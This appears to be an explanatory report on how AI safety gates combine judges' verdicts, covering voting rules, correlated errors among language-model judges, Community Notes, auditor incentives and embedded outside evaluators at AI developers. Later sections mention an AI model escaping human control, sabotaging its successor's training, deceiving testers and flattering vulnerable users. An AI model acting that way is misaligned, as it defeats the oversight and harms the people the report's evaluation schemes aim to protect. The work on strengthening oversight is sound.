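Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence counted how often other researchers had cited the papers. Among the 414 accepted papers, reviewers' scores had almost no correlation with later citations (0.05). Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was 0.22. They concluded that the reviewers were better at recognising weak papers than strong ones. Citations measure quality imperfectly, and correlations tend to be lower within a group that has already been selected, but the result still gives little support for using reviewers' scores to make fine distinctions among the strongest papers.

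AI developers can learn less from outcomes than journals and conferences can. Rejected papers often appear elsewhere and gather citations, but a blocked answer never reaches anyone who could misuse it, so no incident can show that blocking it was a mistake. Incidents can reveal false passes, but only those that somebody notices, reports and traces back to the model. To find false stops, a developer has to have other judges re-examine a random sample of blocked answers.

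## What adding more judges fixes and what it does not

Asking several judges instead of one reduces random mistakes but not mistakes the judges share. The outcome also depends on the rule for combining their verdicts, because the same three opinions can pass a case under one rule and block it under another.

### Votes and vetoes

Suppose three judges each have a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.90, and their errors are independent. Under majority vote, the gate blocks a case if at least two of them flag it. All three flag a dangerous case with probability 0.85³ = 0.614, and exactly two flag it with probability 3 × 0.85² × 0.15 = 0.325. The panel catches about 94% of dangerous cases and, by the same calculation, clears about 97% of harmless ones.

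An any-judge veto blocks a case if at least one judge flags it, which is the same as requiring unanimity to pass it. With three judges, a dangerous case passes only if all three miss it, which happens 0.15³ = 0.3% of the time. But a harmless case also needs all three to clear it, which happens only 0.9³ = 73% of the time. Requiring unanimity to block a case has the opposite effect, letting more dangerous cases through but blocking fewer harmless ones.

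The table applies each rule to 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are dangerous:

| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity | Dangerous outputs passed | Harmless outputs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 0.85 | 0.90 | 3.0 | 98 |
| Majority of three | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.2 | 27 |
| Any-judge veto | 0.997 | 0.73 | 0.07 | 266 |
| Unanimity to block | 0.61 | 0.999 | 7.7 | 1 |

Majority vote is the only one of these rules that improves on a single judge for both kinds of error. The best rule depends on how bad each error is. At this base rate, unanimity to block has the lowest expected harm if a false pass is less than about 4 times as bad as a false stop. Majority vote has the lowest if it is between about 4 and about 200 times as bad, and the veto has the lowest above that.

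These limits follow from how the probability of danger changes with the number of flags. An output has a 93% chance of being dangerous if all three judges flag it, 20% if two do, and 0.5% if only one does. A single flag is therefore weak evidence, but a 1 in 200 chance of disaster can still be a good reason to stop.

Majority vote suits routine work such as labelling ordinary answers. Requiring a unanimous vote to block makes sense where a wrong block does lasting harm, such as permanently closing somebody's account. A veto suits rare but very serious dangers, especially if a flag only sends the case to a more thorough review. But a veto blocks more harmless outputs as the panel grows, and with ten such judges it would block 65% of them.

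Researchers who combine several fact-checkers' verdicts typically use a simple majority vote. Altuncu and colleagues object that this treats all fact-checkers as equally credible and thorough, and as free of political bias.

### Averages and discussion

A majority vote counts whether each judge would block an output, but not how severe the judge thinks it is. Suppose a gate blocks outputs that score 3 or higher for severity. If three judges give scores of 5, 2 and 2, the average is 3, so a gate that uses the average blocks an output that two of the judges would pass. If they give 3, 3 and 1, the average is 2.3, so the gate passes an output that two of them would block. Averaging takes a judge's serious alarm into account, but it also lets one judge with an extreme view decide the result.

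Averaging judges' scores helps little with borderline cases. In the earlier example, a judge whose errors had a standard deviation of 0.8 passed an output with a true severity of 3.2 about 40% of the time, although the limit was 3. The average of three independent judges has a standard deviation of 0.8 ÷ √3 = 0.46 and still passes it 33% of the time. Getting that below 10% would take 27 independent judges.

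Judges can also discuss a case before they decide. This should help most when they know different things, for example when only one has noticed that an answer names a working substitute for a banned chemical. *In Crowd Veritas* (Soprano, 2023) describes professional fact-checkers who revise their assessments together until they reach a consensus.

Discussion doesn't always produce agreement. Allen and colleagues had three fact-checkers begin with a trial set of 20 articles and discuss any substantial disagreements. The researchers concluded that these disagreements were reasoned and did not come from misunderstandings or sloppiness. The fact-checkers then rated the remaining articles separately, and their overall agreement was only fair.

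A confident or senior judge may also persuade the others to accept a wrong verdict, and three verdicts that follow one person's opinion are little more informative than one. Judges can reduce this influence by writing down their own verdicts before they talk. If the set includes cases with known answers, the developer can then count how often discussion corrected a mistake and how often it introduced one.

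### Weighting judges by accuracy

If some judges are more accurate than others, their verdicts should count for more. A developer with enough known cases can measure each judge's accuracy directly. Without known cases, it can use a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 to estimate patients' true answers from recorded ones, as *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) explains. The method estimates the right answers and the judges' error rates together. *Ensemble learning using individual neonatal data for seizure detection* (2022) sets out the version for yes-or-no verdicts, which works roughly as follows:

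1. Give each case a starting probability of being dangerous, such as the share of judges who flagged it.
2. Treat these probabilities as correct, and use them to estimate the base rate and each judge's sensitivity and specificity.
3. Use those estimates to recalculate the probability that each case is dangerous.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Step 3 starts with the base-rate odds that a case is dangerous. Each flag multiplies the odds by sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity), and each clearance multiplies them by (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity. Suppose 10% of cases are dangerous, judge A has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95, and judges B and C each have a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.80. If only A flags a case, the odds are 1/9 × 19 × 0.375 × 0.375 = 0.30, a probability of 23%. If B and C flag a case but A clears it, the probability is 7%. A majority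 vote would block the second case and pass the first, even though the first is more likely to be dangerous.

The method makes several strong assumptions. Each judge must behave consistently throughout, and the judges' errors must be independent once the true answer is fixed, as *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) notes. *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) points out that the method also ignores how difficult each case is. A judge who gets tired becomes less consistent, and borderline cases make all the judges more likely to err at once.

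The assumption of independence matters most for a safety gate. Without known answers, the method estimates judges' accuracy only from how well they agree with others. If B and C both believe that a disclaimer makes dangerous instructions harmless, they will often agree with each other. The method may then rate them as reliable and A, who disagrees, as often wrong. Even a few dozen cases with known answers could expose this error.

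### The effective number of judges

The usual measure of how much shared error costs is the *effective number of judges*:

effective number = *n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*]

Here *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. The judges count as *n* independent judges when *r* is 0, and as only one when *r* is 1. Three judges with a correlation of 0.5 count as 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5 independent judges.

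For the output with a severity of 3.2, the average of those three judges gives a false pass about 38% of the time, barely better than a single judge's 40%. Adding more judges of the same kind cannot raise the effective number of judges above 1 ÷ *r*, which here is 2. The average of a thousand such judges would still pass the output 36% of the time, more often than the average of three independent judges would.

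Shared errors do the most damage to the any-judge veto. Suppose the guidelines omit a type of danger that makes up 5% of dangerous cases, so all three judges miss it. If each judge's sensitivity is still 0.85 and their other errors are independent, the correlation between their misses is about 0.3. Under majority vote, false passes rise from 61 to 79 per 1,000 dangerous cases. Under the veto, they rise from about 3 to 51, fifteen times the figure for independent judges. Adding more judges would not bring them below 50.

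The best measurements come from AI judges, because researchers can easily give many of them the same questions. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine language models from seven companies whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer was the majority opinion of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time.

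The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the questions, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. Other ways of combining the votes made little difference. The Dawid and Skene method was right on 70.7%, and weighting the models by their measured accuracy gave 72.2%.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found that more accurate judges can be less independent. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which of two answers was better. On a general test, each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4 independent judges. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset for safety training, their average accuracy fell to 71% and the correlation was 0.60. Their majority vote was right on only 68% of those pairs.

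Some of these shared errors may come from mistakes in the reference answers. If a reference answer is wrong, every judge who gives the right answer appears to make the same error. This would matter most for very accurate judges, who make few other errors. In Kohli's study, some of the "errors" may also be reasonable minority readings of an ambiguous sentence. But when Kohli looked only at questions on which at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were still worth no more than 2.7 judges.

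People seem to be more independent of each other. Kohli estimated that ten people drawn at random from the original annotators would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, depending on the dataset, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. The estimate covers a general crowd judging everyday sentences, and ten specialists with similar training could well be less independent.

### Where shared errors come from

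Guidelines are one source of shared errors, because every judge who follows them inherits their gaps and ambiguities. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports that human annotators systematically misinterpreted parts of their instructions, and attributes this to ambiguous wording. Training can be another source, because the practice sessions that raise agreement between judges can also teach every judge the trainer's mistakes.

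Outside evaluators often depend on information from the developer. If three of them receive the same incomplete answer about a model's training, all three may reach the same wrong conclusion, however carefully they work. The same can happen if they all test a version of the model that differs from the one the public will use.

Errors that judges share because of their professional outlook are harder to notice. Computer security specialists might all look for stolen passwords and overlook emotional manipulation, which a psychologist would notice. Uscinski raises this kind of problem with fact-checkers, arguing that they may agree because they share political views.

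Choosing judges from different organisations may not make their errors independent. In Kohli's study, errors by models from different companies were almost as closely correlated as errors by models from the same company. Changing the wording of the question made no real difference, and having the models reason step by step made their errors more similar. Hossain and colleagues increased independence by combining leading models with smaller, weaker ones, which raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8 on the general test. However, the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models, so adding weak judges can increase independence without improving the verdict.

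Hossain and colleagues found that no single rule for combining judgments worked best for every pattern of shared error. They recommend choosing between rules by testing them on a small set of trusted cases. When they did this for eight datasets on factual accuracy, plain majority vote performed best on all of them.

### A crowd against three fact-checkers

Large groups of ordinary people are another possible source of independent opinions. Allen and colleagues tested this with the 207 articles that their three professional fact-checkers had rated. They recruited 1,128 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person read only the headline and opening of 20 articles and rated them on seven questions related to accuracy. Half were also told who had published each article. The fact-checkers could spend up to 30 minutes researching each article, while crowd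 members spent an average of 36 seconds on each.

Allen and colleagues then averaged the ratings of groups with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. When raters could see the publisher, the average rating of eight people correlated at 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average, which was not significantly below the correlation of 0.62 between individual fact-checkers. With 22 people, the correlation was 0.66, significantly above 0.62. They concluded that a small, balanced crowd can match professionals.

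The comparison makes the crowd look somewhat better than it was, because the average of three fact-checkers' ratings is less noisy than the ratings of one. If a fourth fact-checker agreed with the other three as well as they agreed with each other, the fourth's ratings would correlate at about 0.72 with the average of the three. The crowd of 22 therefore came close to matching a single fact-checker but probably did not do better. This is still impressive for people who had not read the articles, and a crowd of ten cost only about 90 cents per article.

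A crowd of 26 people correctly classified 83% of articles as true or not true when the professional fact-checkers were unanimous, but 74% when they disagreed. Choosing only people with more political knowledge, or with higher scores on a test of analytical thinking, did not significantly improve the final result, though it roughly halved the number of people needed to match the fact-checkers. Individual participants often misjudged headlines, so these findings support using a crowd's average rather than any one member's opinion.

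Later research generally supports these findings. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (Wack, Warren and Alam, 2026) cites studies that confirmed them on other platforms, with other material and in other countries. Soprano's crowdsourcing experiments also found that non-experts' judgments of truthfulness often matched experts'. But Wack and colleagues also describe a comparison of volunteers' notes with expert fact-checks in which the crowd matched experts in some settings and failed to produce usable results in others.

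Crowds may be less useful for technical dangers. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) cites research in which crowds' credibility ratings were closer to journalism experts' ratings than to science experts'. Most people can notice a suspicious headline, but few could tell whether a set of laboratory instructions would work. Averaging a crowd's answers won't supply knowledge that nearly everyone in it lacks.

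### How Community Notes looks for agreement between opponents

Allen and colleagues decided who rated which article in their experiment. They warned that the results might not apply where people choose what to rate, as they do in Community Notes, the fact-checking system of the social network X. Users there write short notes to correct misleading posts, and other users rate the notes. The system publishes a note only if users who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

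*Birdwatch* (2022), named after an earlier version of the system, introduced the method. Andreou and Sirivianos describe its basic model, which works in five steps:

1. Raters call a note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", and the system records these as 1, 0.5 and 0.
2. The algorithm searches for the numbers that best reproduce all the ratings with this formula: predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint).
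3. Nobody tells the algorithm what the raters believe. It infers their viewpoints from the ratings, so people who rate the same notes alike receive similar viewpoint scores.
4. The algorithm penalises large values for leniency and helpfulness five times as heavily as large values for viewpoint. It therefore explains support for a note by shared viewpoint wherever it can.
5. The system publishes a note if its helpfulness score is high enough and it passes some further checks, one of which excludes notes with an extreme viewpoint score.

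A simplified example shows how this differs from counting votes. Suppose the overall average rating is 0.5 and raters belong to two camps, with viewpoints of +1 and −1. Five raters from each camp rate one note, and four in each camp call it helpful. Its average rating is 0.8, and viewpoint explains none of the support, so its helpfulness score is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Another note gets eight "helpful" ratings from the first camp and two "not helpful" ratings from the second. Its average is also 0.8, but giving the note a viewpoint score of 0.5 predicts every rating exactly, so its helpfulness score is 0.

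To account for shared error, the algorithm gives little weight to agreement among eight people with the same outlook, because they may all be making the same mistake. Dawid and Skene's method might instead treat those eight people as reliable because they agree so often.

### What the system misses

X publishes few of the Community Notes that people write. Andreou and Sirivianos examined 2.33 million notes in data from June 2026 and found that X had published 10.85% of them. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) found a similar share, 10.0%, for notes from 2022 to 2024. About 30% of those published notes later disappeared, because the algorithm updates a note's score as new ratings arrive. Once a note was public, people with views opposed to its author's gave it more negative ratings.

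Coverage is even lower among posts that people doubt. Wack and Warren found published notes on only 3.3% of the 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok to check, and on 7.0% of the posts that Grok judged false.

Speed is a further problem. Wack and colleagues cite research finding that notes took an average of 26 hours to appear. They also cite an estimate that notes reduce reposts by about half if they appear within 12 hours, but have very little effect after 47 hours. In Wack and Warren's sample, the typical published note appeared 7.3 hours after somebody first asked Grok about the post, while Grok typically answered in about a minute. Since February 2026, X has tried to combine the two approaches with AI-assisted "Collaborative Notes", which *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) examines.

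The notes that do appear seem to be fairly accurate. Chuai and colleagues cite earlier studies showing that the algorithm selects accurate notes with broad support. Wack and Warren's figures allow a rough check against Grok's verdicts. Among posts that had a published note and a clear verdict from Grok, Grok judged about a fifth to be true. More than a third of the notes on those true-rated posts only added context or corrected a detail, without disputing the main claim. The rest did conflict with Grok's verdict, but Grok may have been wrong in many of those cases.

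Wack and colleagues suggest that the system also favours easy cases. They studied 2,250 posts about vaccines and asked 382 people how hard each claim would be to check. Posts rated easiest to check received a published note 9.3% of the time, compared with 5.0% for the hardest. Volunteers wrote just as many notes about the hard claims, but fewer people rated those notes. The people surveyed agreed very little about which claims were hard (ICC of 0.075), so the size of this effect is uncertain, though random disagreement would normally make a real effect look smaller.

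A single viewpoint score also cannot represent every kind of disagreement. Andreou and Sirivianos found two main divisions among raters, one between left and right and another that they interpret as trust in institutions. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that hardly divided left from right, X had published 71.5% of those that divided raters least along the second division and 11.7% of those that divided them most. The notes published less often may have been worse, and adding a second viewpoint score would not by itself have led X to publish them. But the designers of such a system have to decide which opposing groups need to agree.

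In simulations from *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), the algorithm failed to publish many helpful notes even under ordinary assumptions about bias. Deliberate manipulation could make matters worse. Wack and colleagues report that, in the same simulations, coordinated raters making up 5% to 20% of the total could completely suppress helpful notes on chosen subjects.

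What a safety gate does when judges disagree may matter more than the formula it uses to combine their judgments. Community Notes shows a warning only when opposing camps agree on it, so a disputed post stays up without one. As a result, it rarely puts warnings on accurate posts but misses many misleading ones. A developer using the same method to screen dangerous outputs would probably want the opposite default, releasing an output only if the camps agree that it is safe.

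### When the disagreement is about values

All these rules combine several opinions into one verdict, and critics object that this can hide legitimate differences between judges. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) distinguishes such differences from removable noise. Three judges' scores of 3, 3 and 3 have the same average as scores of 1, 3 and 5, but the second set may reflect a serious dispute about what counts as harm. In Jafari and colleagues' study, an average of the three psychiatrists' scores would have reflected a standard that none of them held.

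The objection is stronger when the people most affected are a minority. If an answer insults a small religious group, nine raters from outside the group may notice nothing wrong and outvote the one member who does. Allen and colleagues warn that crowd methods should not let majorities certify untruths about marginalised groups. Looking for agreement between large political camps doesn't solve this, because both camps may overlook the same insult. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) describes the consensus in Community Notes as computed by an algorithm without direct deliberation, and cites the argument that reaching agreement is partly a social task.

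A gate can keep this information by reporting the disagreement beside the verdict. For example, a report could record that two judges passed the answer and one would have blocked it because it might encourage self-harm, rather than just "passed". The people who set the policy could then see which questions the judges disagree on and decide whose standard should apply. This takes little extra work in a release evaluation, where a few experts write a long report, but it is harder with training labels, which often record only which answer won.

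Somebody still has to decide the case after the split is reported. A two-to-one vote also does not show whether the dissenting judge made a mistake or holds a different principle. The simplest way to find out is to ask the judge for a reason and, some weeks later, to include the same case again without telling them. The judge will probably change the verdict if it was a mistake, and should repeat it if it came from a different principle.

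## How payment, access and publication rights affect outside judges

Judges can see that a case is dangerous and still report that it is safe if they would lose money, future work or access by reporting honestly. These errors mostly favour the party being judged, so at a safety gate they tend to produce false passes. Adding judges does little to help if the same company chooses and pays them all, because they all have the same reason to be lenient.

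### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on this problem comes from pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required many polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions and reports to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant chose its own auditor and paid the fee directly, so an auditor who reported a violation could expect the plant to hire someone else the following year.

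Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years. The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half of them, chosen at random, came under new rules:

- Plants could no longer pick their auditor. The experiment assigned one at random.
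- Auditors received a fixed fee from a common pool instead of payment from the plant.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of each auditor's readings soon afterwards, which the researchers called backchecks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those from the backchecks.

At the other plants, which kept the usual system, auditors reported that 7% exceeded the limit for particulate matter (dust and soot in the air), while backchecks found that 59% did. Even if every violation they reported was real, the auditors caught only about 12% of the plants over the limit (7 ÷ 59). They also tended to report values just under the limit. Honest measurement errors would have fallen on both sides of it, so the auditors were probably adjusting or inventing their readings.

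Across all pollutants, 29% of the reports under the usual system wrongly stated that a plant complied. The new rules cut such false reports by 80%, which implies a rate of about 6%. Plants under the new rules also reduced their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical variation between plants. The reductions came mainly from the worst polluters, which makes sense because the regulator reserved its heaviest penalties for extreme violations, and honest reports made those penalties more likely.

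Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new rules. They evidently had the skill and equipment to measure emissions correctly, so training would not have solved the problem.

The experiment cannot show how much each rule contributed, because the researchers introduced most of them together. A hypothetical example suggests that the rules reinforce each other. Suppose a client is worth 100 a year to an auditor, and honestly reporting a violation carries a 60% risk of losing that client. An honest report then costs the auditor 60 on average, while a false report costs nothing if nobody checks it. If backchecks catch one false report in five, the penalty for getting caught would have to exceed 300 to outweigh the expected loss from honesty. Random assignment removes the risk of losing the client, so a much smaller penalty would be enough.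 But without backchecks, randomly assigned auditors could still invent numbers to save effort, or accept a bribe.

### Who pays for a bond rating

Credit ratings give better evidence about the effect of payment alone. Rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, and investors used to pay for these grades through subscriptions. In the early 1970s, Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974.

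Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the ratings that Moody's and S&P gave to the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than S&P. Once S&P also charged issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds where it had more reason to please the issuer, such as those likely to bring in larger fees.

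Higher ratings could be accurate if issuers who pay an agency also give it more information, though this would not easily explain why the increase depended on the fees at stake. The agencies had reputations to protect, but an analyst could resolve a few doubtful cases in the client's favour and produce the same pattern without inventing a number or feeling dishonest.

Outside evaluators of AI probably resemble the rating agencies more than the Gujarat auditors. Most care about their standing among other researchers, who would notice crude falsification. Pressure from a developer seems more likely to affect borderline judgments, such as whether to call a risk "low" or "moderate", or which test to drop when time runs short.

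### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

An engineer can backcheck a pollution reading by measuring the same chimney a week later and comparing the result with a numerical limit, but nobody has an equivalent measurement for whether an AI system would try to escape human control. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science of this risk is too immature for talk of "auditing", because companies rarely make standardised claims that anyone could verify or falsify. If two evaluators disagreed, a backcheck would therefore not show whether one of them had given in to pressure or simply judged differently.

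Random assignment also needs a supply of interchangeable auditors. Few organisations can evaluate the most advanced models, and they specialise in different things, so a lottery could assign a biosecurity question to experts on deception.

The law required the Gujarat plants to undergo an audit, but AI developers have mostly volunteered for evaluation, so they can refuse an evaluator instead of trying to influence one. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing.

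Access matters more than money in AI evaluation. A pollution auditor mainly needs to reach the chimney, but an AI evaluator needs unreleased models, training records and people willing to explain them. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. An organisation with that much money does not need a developer's fees, but it still needs the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model.

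Apollo Research argues that testing only the finished model is not enough, partly because a model could do serious harm inside the company long before release, for example by sabotaging the training of its successor. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of the model. Even an honest evaluator who sees only the finished model could therefore miss the main danger.

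### Contracts before embedding

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the contracts it used before it brought evaluators inside the company. Testers needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing their work. The contracts classed both their terms and the testers' findings about unreleased models as OpenAI's confidential information. OpenAI said that it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and that testers had published work in several areas, such as scheming and cybersecurity.

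OpenAI offered to pay all its assessors, though some declined, and stated that payment never depended on results. This rules out the most direct conflict of interest, but a company can still pay a tester in full for an unwelcome report and never hire them again. The auditors in Gujarat faced a similar conflict because they had to worry about next year's contract.

Access in this period mainly meant access to models. In survey answers published in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI reported giving outside assessors early versions of its o3 model as well as the final release candidates.

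METR obtained better terms for its first Frontier Risk Report in 2026, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It wrote a private report for each company. The companies could then decide which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but METR kept editorial control of the public report. These terms did not immediately become standard. METR's June summary of GPT-5.6 Sol still needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team.

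### Anthropic's arrangements

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. METR was the first evaluator to receive this access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment and workspace. Kanehiro Akinai (2026), in a Japanese report, describes their access to tools and systems as almost equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment team.

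*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) notes that Anthropic can require narrow redactions of sensitive material but cannot veto METR's conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the relevant evidence could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore wants evaluators to see the evidence in private and publish reasoned conclusions. Its other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish than METR.

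A dispute over how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research shows the value and limits of access and publication rights. In August, Anthropic wrote in its public risk report that AI was accelerating its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, a private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR had read the private version and wrote publicly that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR could therefore correct a misleading impression, but Brinsa objects that the public received a verdict without most of the evidence behind it.

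Anthropic's agreement with the consulting firm Accenture creates a more obvious conflict of interest. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and safeguards from inside Anthropic, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Anthropic will pay for the evaluations directly. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A firm that depends on Claude might hesitate to publish a finding that would force Anthropic to withdraw the model.

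Anthropic acknowledges part of this problem, saying it would prefer funding from a common pool or from governments but that neither exists yet. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) adds that nobody has set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. The lack of other funding is a fair reason to start with direct payment, but it becomes weaker with time, because a few large developers could create a pool themselves if they agreed on somebody independent to distribute the money.

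Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR lacks independence, staff and authority. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that under the rules for accountants, someone who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would have a conflict of interest.

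Social ties do not show that METR has softened a conclusion, and its public correction of the research-speed claim suggests it is willing to embarrass Anthropic. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer, because it would apply even if every METR employee were impartial. Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors describes METR's access better than its authority, because Anthropic can withdraw that access whenever it likes, while a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisor.

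### OpenAI's arrangements

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, similarly promised "employee-like access" in September. The agreements OpenAI announced in November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire are more limited, and their terms differ.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives an unusually complete account of the terms of an outside review. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. Its staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' raw reasoning. They also get selected evaluations and many records from earlier training and testing. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce judges that this access is not comparable to an employee's. It will publish its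 requests and OpenAI's answers, so readers will at least learn what it was unable to examine.

Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the cost of computing and provides equipment and workspace. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is reasonable for people who will handle trade secrets, but it also gives OpenAI a way to exclude someone it expects to be difficult.

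The limits on publication are more serious. OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish any results about internal-only models. If Transluce found that such a model deceived its testers, the public would not learn this from the report. The ban covers the stage of development that Apollo Research considers especially dangerous. The complete report goes to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

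Apollo Research's terms protect unfavourable findings more explicitly. According to statements quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. It calls such rights "meta-transparency" and considers them essential to the agreement.

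Information from employees is harder for Apollo to publish, because Apollo must either confirm it independently or have OpenAI formally attest to it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may report the refusal. Suppose an employee mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the logs. Without that evidence or OpenAI's attestation, it could probably say only that OpenAI had declined to attest to something relevant, which gives readers much less to judge.

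METR's proposed assessment covers misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. OpenAI selected the run, but METR would set its own priorities within it. The largest run seems a reasonable choice because the most capable models tend to come from such runs. An evaluator could still learn more by choosing some runs at random, as the engineers in Gujarat did with the readings they repeated, because a company would not know in advance which records outsiders would examine.

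Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will mainly serve OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work. Goodfire may well help make OpenAI's models safer, but that is a different job from judging them independently. Mowshowitz also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal suggests that its founders care about more than money, but a firm that a developer might later buy could also have an incentive to stay on good terms with that developer.

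In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, criticised the programme's narrow scope. She objected that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Conversations with staff can reveal things an evaluator has not thought to ask about. If an OpenAI employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, its assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would give an employee who wants to report a problem discreetly good reason not to try.

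OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also noted that no standards for embedded evaluation exist. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on assurance, described the access as deep and focused on the tools and models that matter most for the safety claims. Evaluators could hardly read everything in six weeks, but if OpenAI chooses the relevant tools, they are less likely to find problems that OpenAI has overlooked.

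OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This is clearly sensible for some findings, such as a method that defeats a model's safeguards against biological weapons, because publishing it could cause the harm that the evaluation was meant to prevent. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* therefore provides for advance notice of clearly defined security vulnerabilities that a developer can fix, but it treats behavioural flaws separately. If a model tends to flatter vulnerable users, for example, a long delay mainly protects the company, while the public keeps using the model without a warning.

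### Five minimum conditions

On 18 September 2026, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked frontier AI companies to accept the following terms:

1. Evaluators have full editorial control and are meaningfully independent. They are not owned or governed by an AI company, do no other significant business with it, and accept no reward that depends on their findings.
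2. Companies embed several expert organisations, which may explain where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators publish their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board. Redactions are time-limited and protect only specific interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
4. Companies do not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and evaluators can rely on continued funding if they publish them.
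5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with relevant staff.

The signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, as well as people from METR, Transluce and SecureBio, which are evaluators themselves. Evaluators have an interest in gaining more access and secure funding, but several of the conditions would also restrict them. Accenture's agreement with Anthropic, announced the same day, appears to break the rule against other significant business.

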